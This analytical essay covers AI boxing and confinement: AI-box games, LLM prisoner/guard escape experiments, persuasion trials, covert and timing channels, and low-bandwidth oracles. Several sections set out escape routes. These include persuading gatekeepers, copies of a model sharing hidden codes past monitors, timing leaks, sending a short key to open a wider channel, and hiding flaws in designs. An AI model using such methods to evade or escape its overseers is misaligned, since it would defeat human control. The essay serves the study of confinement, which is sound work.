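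The AI's player used no unusual cleverness, and the result is less clear-cut than it looks. Before the game, he had proposed a backstory in which the gatekeeper headed the project and employed competent engineers. A third person who reviewed the log thought this might have made the gatekeeper trust the AI a little more, though probably not enough to decide the game. The gatekeeper also hadn't looked at the clock, and he typed his answer after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the point at which the players had agreed the AI would lose.

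In the undated loss, the AI never got out, which Yudkowsky's rules required it to do to win, because the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy and kept going away to check with colleagues. But the gatekeeper did give the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and released nanobots the AI had designed into the atmosphere.

### How much the wins prove

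One honest win against a person who said no argument could persuade them to open the box is a serious problem for anyone else who claims the same. The people playing the AI were only human, and most had just a few hours. A superintelligence could presumably do anything they did. So the games are decent evidence that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is a poor guide to whether they can.

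They are much worse evidence about $q$ for a careful gatekeeper. Suppose people have played 200 games and the AI won ten of them, or 5 per cent. If players wrote about all ten wins but only ten of the 190 losses, the AI would have won half the published games. Something like this probably happens. A reader of Datawitch's account who had won "predictably" as the gatekeeper wondered whether others in that position don't report it, and a second reader mentioned an easy win against a friend in about 2015. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage did report their losses, so their joint record of 6 wins in 11 games is less distorted in this way. But they are the two best-known players because they won, so their rate is weak evidence of how an ordinary player would do.

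Tuxedage seems to have held conflicting views. He had claimed that winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy", but in the post meant to support this, he also told gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception was a statistical anomaly.

The size of the stakes may matter too. Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 or $20, but only one of the three played for thousands of dollars. The gatekeeper who lost that game said he had intended to ignore the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason to win. That explanation is plausible, but five games are too few to establish it. If the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 30 per cent chance that both of Yudkowsky's losses fell among the three high-stakes games.

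A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than a few thousand dollars. One reader of Datawitch's account objected that players know they are not unleashing a dangerous machine, so they may let the AI out simply to end a long evening politely. This is a strong objection to reading the win rate as an estimate of $q$, but it is incomplete, because the incentives to open a real box would also be real. An imaginary cure for cancer tempts a gatekeeper only as far as they care about the story, while a gatekeeper with a sick relative would find a real cure much harder to turn down. Datawitch adds that a real gatekeeper would have to hold out through eight-hour shifts against something far more capable than Ra.

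Some gatekeepers remain certain they would win. Under the same account, one offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000, or up to ten times those amounts, that no human player could get past him. He predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone with more than about a 9 per cent chance of getting out.

#### Secrecy

Outsiders cannot tell what happened in most of the wins. The AI's player might have paid the gatekeeper, or persuaded them that announcing a loss would make people take the danger of AI seriously. The second possibility is more worrying because many of the players already believed in that danger. Yudkowsky's losses count somewhat against it, because someone who had staged his early wins would probably not have then risked thousands of dollars on a genuine game.

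A reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether anyone had paid a bribe. Someone had already done this for one game, Tuxedage's win against SoundLogic, and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. That rules out the crudest explanations for the result, such as bribery, but it doesn't show whether the argument would have worked on a person with something to lose.

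Datawitch defended the secrecy on different grounds, saying that the conversation with Ra included things Datawitch would not have wanted on a public website and would have gone differently if either player had expected an audience. If so, the published logs come from a tamer version of the game. This fits with Tuxedage's advice against ever playing a friend, because a friend knows which arguments will hurt and a good AI player risks doing lasting damage to the friendship. Ra had the advantage of knowing which arguments would hurt Datawitch. A boxed AI would start without that knowledge, but Datawitch points out that an AI that could read someone's old chat logs would know them about as well as a housemate does.

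#### One gatekeeper, alone, with no time to reflect

Just after the game, SoundLogic was not sure whether releasing the AI had been right, and was more interested in how the decision would look in a week. SoundLogic eventually no longer stood by it, having gone through something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out. If the release had needed a second confirmation some days later, the AI would probably have stayed in the box.

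Requiring several gatekeepers to agree can also lower the AI's chance of getting out. If it has an even chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, and their decisions are independent, it persuades all three only one time in eight. But their decisions may not be independent. An argument that works on one engineer may well work on colleagues with the same training, and an AI that can speak to each of them separately could tell each one that the others are about to give in. Yudkowsky listed a committee among the variants that others might try, along with a judge who would decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted a Trojan horse. He also passed on Hal Finney's suggestion that gatekeepers answer questions in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed they were.

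The gatekeeper's inability to end the conversation also matters. Yudkowsky later described a harder version in which the gatekeeper can win at any time by typing that the AI is destroyed, and may do so at once, so the AI's player gets only a sentence or so. He had not played this version, but thought he would have a decent chance against someone who believed they could hold a superhuman AI. Most techniques that players describe, such as building immersion or wearing the gatekeeper down, would be useless under that rule.

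One reply is that even a small $q$ matters. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of talking its gatekeeper into switching off the other safeguards, extra engineering can't make the box more than 99 per cent secure. The gatekeeper from Yudkowsky's expensive win, who still favoured boxing where it makes sense, answered that other measures can make an attempt less likely, for instance by giving the AI a fairly good alternative to trying. I think both points are right, since the first is about the chance that the AI succeeds once it tries, and the second is about the chance that it tries.

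### Language models as prisoner and guard

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, ran something close to an AI-box game with language models on both sides, although they based it on the Stanford Prison Experiment. One copy of a language model played a prison guard and another played a prisoner. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The prisoner's goal was to get an extra hour in the yard in half the scenarios and to escape in the other half, while the guard's goal was always to maintain order.

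The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five openly available models and discarded two that repeatedly failed to stay in their assigned roles. Human annotators read the conversations and recorded whether the prisoner had succeeded.

| Model | Extra yard time granted | Escape granted | Prisoner never tried to argue for escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65% | 3% | 91% |
| Command-r | 51% | 5% | 68% |
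| Orca2 | 23% | 7% | 48% |

The low escape rates seem to owe a good deal to prisoners who never tried, and not only to guards who were hard to persuade. Most of the Llama3 prisoners never asked to escape. If the percentages in each row share the same base, about a third of the Llama3 prisoners who did try got out, compared with roughly one in six for Command-r and one in eight for Orca2. These fractions are very rough because they come from around ten escapes or fewer per model.

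When persuasion worked, it usually did so within the prisoner's first three messages, whereas gatekeepers in the human games tended to give way after hours. The guard's personality, which the experimenters set in the instructions, also mattered a great deal. All of these models are far weaker than those of 2026, and a model playing a guard has no job, family or future to worry about. The study is better evidence of how readily such models follow a script than of whether a human guard would give in.

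### Trials on human subjects

Controlled trials avoid most of the problems with the AI-box experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to an AI or a person, measure the participants' views before and after, and publish the failures along with the successes.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared language models with people who could earn money by persuading. They included attempts to deceive, whereas much earlier work looked at AI arguing for the truth. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the humans at leading people to both right and wrong answers.

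The human persuaders in such a trial are ordinary people recruited online, and a skilled persuader might do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each subject rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

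The researchers gave the humans every advantage they could think of. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered a top prize of £1,000. Finally, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

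| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effect is the shift in agreement compared with the control group. The last lead is calculated by estimating the AI's effect separately for each experiment, which puts its lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 rather than 4.6. For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to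 distinguish from chance. None of these debaters or online workers had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. In all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Subjects could barely detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with the subjects' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

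The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Subjects received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, subjects who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

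### From an opinion to an open door

These are large effects for 15 minutes of text, and they show that AI is more persuasive than an average person. But a gatekeeper is a different kind of target, and it isn't obvious what these effects imply about an AI's ability to persuade one.

If a gatekeeper's agreement with "I should release it now" starts at 5 out of 100, the average shift of 13 points would raise it only to 18, and nobody would open the box at that level. But some people move more than the average. Among subjects who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, against 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. The AI's lead was also larger among people who started out less favourable, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly be because those who already agreed had less room to move.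 Applying these results to a gatekeeper would require knowing how strongly the opponents had felt, since many people have mild views about British policy that they have never had to defend, while a gatekeeper's only job is to hold one particular view.

The subjects also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, and nobody warned them that it might be dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues mention evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. This weakens the objection a little, but a label is a much weaker warning than a briefing that says "it will try to make you open the door, and you must refuse whatever it says". The right experiment would give subjects this briefing and pay them to refuse.

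The donation experiment looks closer to a release, since the subjects did something. But the figure of three times as much money combines how many people gave with how much they gave. Opening a box is a yes-or-no decision, so the comparable number is the share of people who gave anything. The AI raised this share by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and much of its advantage came from larger gifts. Each subject could also give at most £1, which they had just received, to a cause few people object to.

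When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their subjects in September 2026, most of the persuasive effect had faded. In the policy experiments, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The fading hardly matters if the AI needs only one decision, because a gatekeeper who later regrets letting it out has still let it out. It matters a lot if the rules require the gatekeeper to confirm the decision after a long delay. Even then, the AI might keep talking to the gatekeeper during the delay, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or build on it.

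The limited evidence on repetition, however, suggests that it works against a dishonest persuader. Schoenegger and colleagues found that people complied less over repeated interactions once the AI had proved unreliable. A gatekeeper who talks to the same AI for months has many chances to discover that it is unreliable. This helps only if the AI makes mistakes the gatekeeper can check, and an AI with a long-term plan would have good reason to avoid them until it sends the message it needs the gatekeeper to act on.

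The result about volume is encouraging for people who design boxes, since it is easy to limit an AI to fifty words every minute and a half. But the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as an elite debater with extra coaching, so the limit removed its lead but left most of its persuasive effect. The models tested were also instructed to persuade by supplying facts, and a much smarter system might find a more effective way to use fifty words.

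The AI systems in these trials all tried to persuade because the researchers told them to. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but the results so far are uneven. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked several models to argue for harmful positions, including that people should give up control over AI. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed to argue for the plainly harmful positions, but they refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests involving conspiracy theories or undermining human control. Earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Because all the requests came from a user, the test doesn't show whether any of these models would argue for its own release without being asked.

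## How far narrow channels limit a confined AI

People who worry that a confined AI could persuade them can stop receiving its output. Yudkowsky gives the example of computers under a dozen metres of concrete that nobody may approach, and calls such an AI safe but useless. Chalmers similarly argued that a truly leakproof virtual world is impossible, or at least pointless, because even observing the AI lets information out.

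Many arrangements are possible between sealing an AI in concrete and giving it an open chat window. Its keepers might accept one answer a week from a list of ten, or a single bit that reports whether a proof is correct. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for wide channels and has little bearing on a one-bit reply. Asking an AI to invent a new technology, for example, opens an extremely wide channel, because the people who build the invention will take many steps they don't understand.

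The claim that confinement does little to limit what a superintelligence can achieve assumes that some permitted sequence of outputs leads to freedom or influence, and that the AI can find it. If little information can get out, there may be no such sequence, and if little can get in, the AI may be unable to find one that exists.

### What a menu of ten answers can carry

A reply chosen from ten possible answers carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A hundred such replies carry up to 332 bits, enough for about 42 characters of plain text.

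These numbers limit how much the AI can improve on chance. Suppose the menu has $m$ answers, and let $p_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ eventually leads to the AI's freedom. An AI that answered at random would get free with the average probability, $\bar{p}$. The best answer cannot beat all the answers added together, so

$$\max_i p_i \le \sum_i p_i = m\,\bar{p}$$

An AI that chooses its reply from a menu of ten is at most ten times as likely to get free as one that answers at random, and each extra bit of output can at most double its chance. If random answers would free the AI one time in a million, the best of the ten would free it at most one time in 100,000. This limit holds however intelligent the AI is, but it weakens quickly as the AI gives more replies. Six replies from the same menu make a million possible sequences, so if a random sequence would free the AI one time in a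 million, the best sequence might free it for certain.

The bound is only useful if $\bar{p}$ is small, so it matters who writes the list of options. Suppose a hospital lists ten drugs that its own doctors consider fit for a trial and asks the AI which to test next. Even a malicious AI can do no more harm with one answer than by picking the worst of those ten trials. If the AI designs the ten drugs and the hospital picks one by number, the pick still carries 3.3 bits, but the designs may carry many thousands of bits and could contain anything. The AI's keepers therefore have to count the information in everything it wrote that somebody will read or build.

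Even when people write the menu of options, the AI may pick one for a consequence they didn't foresee when they approved it, so the worst case on the list can be worse than anyone thinks. Options that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A grid operator can shut any one of ten power stations for repairs without trouble, but an AI that chooses which station to shut each morning might have three of them down on the coldest day of the year.

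### Hidden messages in ordinary outputs

A menu limits only the channel the keepers know about. Lampson described a leak through an invoice. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data, and the program's owner has to get a copy of the bill. The program can adjust the total so that its last digits encode some of the data. If the pence can take any value from 00 to 99, they can carry up to 6.6 bits per bill. Lampson thought restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To remove it, he proposed that the customer determine the bill and the service only accept or reject it, as vendors do with purchase orders.

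Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel, because the owner is supposed to receive it. His covert channels include the load on a shared machine. A program can vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and another program can read the pattern from the machine's performance. With a suitable code, any effect on performance, however faint, can carry a message reliably despite the noise. The operating system can mask the pattern by slowing the program down or making unnecessary disk requests. This may be inefficient, so for customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested capping the capacity of the covert channels instead. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

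An AI limited to a menu of ten answers can also convey information through the timing of its replies. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe timing channels as ones that convey information by when something happens rather than what happens. If the AI may reply after any whole number of seconds up to 1,000, the delay carries about 10 bits, three times as much as the answer. Keepers can close this channel by releasing every answer at noon the next day. Silence would still act as an eleventh answer unless they print a default from the menu whenever the AI doesn't reply. These fixes cause little inconvenience when the AI answers once a day, but they would make a conversational service unusable.

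### When one leaked bit is enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that even a small leak can do great harm when the program and its partner outside can both reason about what would hurt most, so capping the size of a leak may not limit the damage. In the paper's version of Lampson's story, the customer cannot reproduce the bill and can only check that it looks roughly plausible. Her only remaining guarantee is a ceiling on the number of leaked bits, equal to the capacity of each bill times the number of bills.

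An ordinary leaky program doesn't favor any part of her records, while a strategic program would choose the most damaging fact. If the program and its partner already regard the same fact as the obvious choice, the program needs to send only the value, and uses no capacity to identify the fact. Such an obvious choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, two people who forgot to arrange a meeting place might both go to the station clock.

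Suppose a clinic's program holds 10,000 pages of records on a government minister, and journalists want to know whether he has dementia. The program can reveal the answer through a sum of money it outputs if a partner outside reads an even number of pence as yes and an odd number as no. Leaking that one bit would do nearly as much harm as leaking all the records, which contain many millions of bits.

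On this account, a cap on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy here means the average number of bits needed to convey the fact, given what the receiver already expects. A yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit. For a diagnosis that one patient in a hundred has, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the clinic would have to eliminate almost the whole leak. Schroeder de Witt says that for a strategic sender this amounts to removing the channel rather than reducing it.

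When the harm is spread over many bits, the same condition is easy to meet. Suppose an AI can escape only by copying itself out, and its files take up a terabyte. At 332 bits a day, this would take about 66 million years, so a narrow channel is an excellent defence against that kind of escape. But the AI could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than a day, and if someone outside could use the key to open a wider channel, the AI could copy out its files in a few hours.

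The note is a conceptual argument and reports no new experiments. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that game theorists already knew a small signal could coordinate people, and that security researchers already knew the harm from a leak need not match its size. His contribution is to apply both points to confinement. To show that his assumptions are realistic, he cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and others in which models trained together under pressure developed simple hidden codes. He admits that known schemes for hiding messages have no principled guarantee of surviving a monitor that alters the traffic, though agents could resend whatever the monitor garbled. Such a monitor can do less when outputs come from a menu, because it can paraphrase an essay to destroy a code in the wording but cannot paraphrase "answer 7".

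He expects the problem to get worse as AI improves, because better overseers would mostly get better at monitoring and capping capacity, while better agents would do more harm with the capacity that remained. This seems right when the secret and the system are both fixed. But overseers can also use their ability to decide what information the program receives. For example, if a clinic never enters a patient's diagnosis, the program can't leak it.

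### An honest gatekeeper

The receiver in Schroeder de Witt's argument knows to look for a message and wants to act on it. An honest gatekeeper does neither. If the AI gives the answer 7 as a code for some plan, she sees only the number, so the hidden code achieves almost nothing.

An operator does, however, act on the plain meaning of the AI's answer. If she asks whether a dam is safe to fill and intends to follow the answer, her question already settles what each reply will lead her to do, and one bit decides whether a valley floods. The rule that one bit can at most double the AI's chances gives no protection here, because a coin toss would cause the flood half the time, and doubling that makes it certain.

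The important difference is that an AI with an accomplice outside can use its bit to convey whichever fact would do the most damage, whereas an AI with an honest gatekeeper can use it only to answer her question. She can therefore keep the harm small by asking questions for which every possible answer is tolerable, for instance by having engineers inspect the dam whatever the AI replies. That makes the answer less valuable, since she still has to pay for the inspection.

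A box that is safe with one honest reader may become unsafe if an accomplice later sees the AI's answers. Another copy of the same model could be that accomplice, because the two copies have the same training and could share conventions without ever having communicated. If the company publishes the AI's answers online, or lets another copy read the logs to save staff time, a hidden code may reach a receiver that the gatekeeper never thought of.

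### Oracles that report only a verified proof

In an imagined conversation with Bob, Alice arrives at one of the narrowest boxes anyone has proposed. She begins with an AI that only answers questions, in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on currents in the transistors, and that the AI might learn to control those currents. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She decides not to tell it about people, and he replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code.

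Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and fixes their timing. She wants to ask which of two policies would do more to protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob still refuses to trust the reply, because a hostile AI could pick whichever policy leads to another hostile AI taking over. A human traitor might want a promise of payment first, but Bob thinks AIs could coordinate across time without one.

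In her last design, the AI's only task is to try to prove a theorem that people chose in advance, using the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which can serve as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

It might work because the AI cannot produce a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, as long as the checker has no flaw the AI can exploit. The AI can only choose whether to supply a proof. The keepers can therefore trust a 1 whatever the AI wants, but a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived.

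Bob grants that the machine would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but he expects his own field, the theory of safe AI, to gain only a week or a month, because the hard part there is thinking of the right theorems. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too. Bob answers that this would bring back a rich channel, through which the AI could slip a deadly trick into the design of its successors.

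#### Getting a whole design through one-bit answers

A related proposal uses interactive proofs to learn much more from one-bit answers. In these proofs, a checker with little computing power asks a powerful but untrustworthy prover a series of questions that depend on random choices. A colour-blind woman can use this method to find out whether two balls differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who sees no difference will be right only half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

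Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker that makes its own random choices can confirm the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play in generalised versions of many board games.

A series of yes-or-no questions can extract a complete design. Suppose engineers have an exact mathematical specification for a circuit. They ask whether any design shorter than 1,000 bits meets it, then vary the limit until they find the length of the shortest one. Next they ask whether a valid design of that length begins with 0, and continue bit by bit. A yes is easy to confirm because the AI can show the checker a design. A no is harder to confirm because it is a claim about every possible design, so the checker needs interactive proofs. The engineers end up with the first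 design in dictionary order among the shortest ones that work.

The question fixed every bit of that design, so the AI chose almost none of the hundreds of bits that crossed the channel. This is a gap in the argument that any channel useful to people must also let the AI do harm. When a question has a single checkable answer, people can receive a lot of information without giving the AI much influence.

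The AI can still withhold proofs. If it can skip any of 100 questions, there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns of answered and skipped questions, so it can send up to 100 bits. It might refuse to help with one project until its keepers move on to another that suits it better. Keepers can limit this by fixing their questions in advance and stopping at the first failure. The AI can then choose only where the session stops, which leaves 101 outcomes, or about 6.7 bits. However, a question too hard for even a cooperative AI would also end the session. Running several different AIs might reveal which ones are withholding proofs, but only if people can judge how hard a question is.

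The larger obstacle is writing the question. Engineers can specify a circuit mathematically, but nobody can do that for a good medicine or a fair law, and it is unclear whether anyone could do it for a molecular machine. A design may also meet its specification and still do harm that the specification did not rule out, by accident rather than by the AI's choice. It is also unclear how much extra computation the AI would need to carry out its side of an interactive proof. The uses that clearly fit the format include finding security holes and breaking ciphers, so the machine's owners could use it to do harm even if the AI never influences anything.

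### Short answers to open questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their low-bandwidth oracle for questions that no proof can settle. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one message would free it. They therefore let it choose only from a list $L$ that leaves out every such message. In the most extreme version, the AI answers a single question with yes or no.

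To allow more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They don't explain how to make the estimate. Schroeder de Witt's argument also suggests that length is a poor guide, because the danger of a short message depends on what its reader is ready to do. Limiting the AI to a list of answers that people have read one by one is safer than limiting the length of its answers.

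One of their examples asks which company's stock will do best over the next week. The AI earns the reward

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the final rank of the one it named. With ten companies, naming the winner earns 1, the fifth-best earns about 0.56 and the worst earns nothing. The trouble is that investors may buy the stock because the AI named it. An AI that sees this coming would name whichever company its own answer would push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. (They avoid the problem altogether in a second design, which rewards the AI only when nobody reads its answer.)

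An oracle can also be useful when success is hard to define. Suppose a foundation has a list of research projects and wants to know which is most promising. It funds the AI's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation's judgement can be entirely subjective. The AI's answer is only a few bits long, but it can be very useful, and the method covers questions about medicine or economics that a proof checker could never handle. The remaining risk lies in the projects themselves, because a dull-looking proposal about computer chips might matter enormously to an AI that cares about the next twenty years.

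For this reason, the reward must depend only on the next answer. An AI that cared about later answers could give a series that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Several AIs can do the same. Suppose the keepers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from the escape. The earlier bound on the advantage over random answers then rises from a factor of 32 to 1,024.

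The safety of a low-bandwidth oracle depends partly on the AI's motives. If training accidentally produces an AI with long-term plans, the list of allowed answers still limits the damage from any one answer, but only the keepers' decision to stop asking limits the damage from a series of answers.

### Keeping the AI ignorant

Chalmers argued that an AI that knows nothing about its keepers would find it hard to manipulate them. Keeping the AI's world leakproof therefore means stopping information from leaking in as well as out, so people could not talk to the AI or give it human texts. Some information would get in anyway, because people designed the AI's world and quirks in the design reveal something about them. He concluded that confinement would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence but might work for a while with earlier and weaker systems.

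Ignorance reduces the chance that the AI will find the right messages, but not the utility it could achieve. How much it reduces that chance depends on how much the AI can infer from very little information.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* suggests that a confined superintelligence could achieve a great deal through a narrow channel. In the story, stars begin to flicker at about one bit per second, and humanity, which has an average IQ of 140 by our standards, works on the signal. After a month and a half it has 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which form one frame of a picture. Further frames arrive ten years apart. By the third, physicists have a good theory of how objects move in the senders' five-dimensional universe. Millennia later they notice that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock", and conclude that the senders are not very bright. Humanity hides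 its intelligence, talks its way onto the senders' internet and has tiny machines built outside. For the senders, all this takes three days from the start of the conversation.

*That Alien Message* is a reply to people who take comfort in the limit on what anyone can learn from finite data. The limit is real, but the story compares it to the power of a supernova, which is finite but enormous. One bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so it takes at least 20 bits to single out one possibility from a million equally likely ones. Twenty bits is very little data, and half a megabyte is vastly more.

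One bold claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist argues that this is wrong, or at least misleading. Three frames are compatible with endless different laws of physics. They cannot show that gravity weakens with distance, and an ordinary camera records only three colour values at each point rather than a full spectrum. A simple simulation could draw the same apple without any gravity. A defender can answer that the true laws are short enough to be among the simpler candidates, and that the claim was only that the AI would consider them. Even if so, an AI considering thousands of hypotheses doesn't yet know which to act on.

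The dispute about the apple matters less for boxing than it seems to, because an AI needs facts about people to persuade a gatekeeper, and people are much harder to predict from first principles than apples. The humans in the story get those facts because the senders talk to them for half an hour and then connect them to a network. The story gives good reason to think that a superintelligence could learn a lot of physics from very little input, but much less reason to think that an AI could escape if it could only choose from ten answers and nobody ever replied.

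#### A limit in bits

A proposal called input boxing would confine an AI by limiting its information about the outside world. Let $I_T$ be the amount of this information the AI has at time $T$, including any from its training, and let $I_X$ be the amount it needs to carry out some action $X$. If $I_T < I_X$, the AI cannot do $X$ however intelligent it is. The AI therefore stays confined as long as it has less information than the easiest possible escape requires.

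The idea draws on a result in control theory. Each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the disorder of that system by at most one bit more than it could have without any information. A little knowledge can still give an AI a lot of power if it opens a lock. Suppose a 50-bit password guards a channel that can take a message of a million bits. An AI that knows the password can send the full million, while one that has to guess has about one chance in $10^{15}$ of being right, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through.

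Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is useful only if the AI can then gather more information, which the box prevents. This reply works for a password that gives access to a library, but it is weaker for one that gives access to a power station, because an AI that already knows what it wants to do there doesn't need to learn anything else.

Nobody knows how to measure $I_X$ for an escape, and it may be small. A gatekeeper's first name and the fact that her son is ill would take perhaps 100 bits. Sensors also let in more than their designers intend. A cheap camera meant to show only typed instructions may pick up vibrations from voices in the next room or interference from nearby magnetic fields.

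Useful work usually requires information too. An AI that designs medicines has to know about human bodies. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone puts it in a box, so its input would have to be limited before training. AIs that find proofs are the easiest to keep ignorant, because they can start from axioms, but even they would learn something about their keepers from the theorems they are asked to prove. Another option is to delay the information an AI receives, for example by at least 24 hours. This would hamper it in fast-moving settings such as stock markets, but it would hardly affect a plan that takes months.

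Falling short of $I_X$ also makes success unlikely rather than impossible. An AI that lacks the last 20 bits of a password can still guess them, with about a one in a million chance of being right. The missing bits protect well if a wrong guess gets the AI shut down, but if nobody notices wrong guesses and it can make a thousand every second, it will try every possibility in less than 18 minutes.

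## Influence through people who follow the AI's advice

If a water company does whatever its boxed AI recommends, the AI in effect controls the valves, although it acts more slowly than it would over a network cable and needs people to carry out its instructions. An AI whose advice people follow this closely may have little to gain from leaving the box.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give the example of Alice, the only person a confined AI may talk to. Her employers hope she will use it to produce technology that no human could design, so she will almost certainly have to carry out steps she doesn't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act physically through Alice.

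This argument doesn't depend on the AI manipulating Alice, although people often assume it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI probably could manipulate her. But even if she is suspicious, immune to flattery, and never considers opening the box, she still builds the AI's designs because that is her job. The trials of AI persuasion therefore have little bearing on her case.

The argument works only if Alice cannot check the designs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to someone trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race that has a powerful incentive to trick them. If she could confirm that a design did what she had asked for and nothing else, she could build it safely regardless of the AI's goals.

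### When checking a design is easier than finding it

For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. A school can check a timetable for clashes much faster than it can write one. Confirming by hand that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes about a minute, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes longer. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product. Multiplication is just as reliable a check when a superintelligence supplies the factors, because wrong factors cannot multiply to the right number.

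In these cases the test covers everything people care about. Alice's test also has to establish that the design does nothing else, which is much harder. A single demonstration can show that a pump controller works, but showing that it never misbehaves means ruling out every situation in which it might. Suppose the controller reads a 64-bit number and fails on exactly one value. Testing every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Engineers might find the flaw faster by reading the program, but an AI trying to hide it could make the program very hard to read.

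Physical products are even harder to check, because every test takes time. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which means a thousand reactions among a million patients. A two-year trial also cannot reveal a harm that begins in year ten. Drug companies accept these gaps partly because nobody designs a drug to cause harm that its trial is sure to miss, but an AI could.

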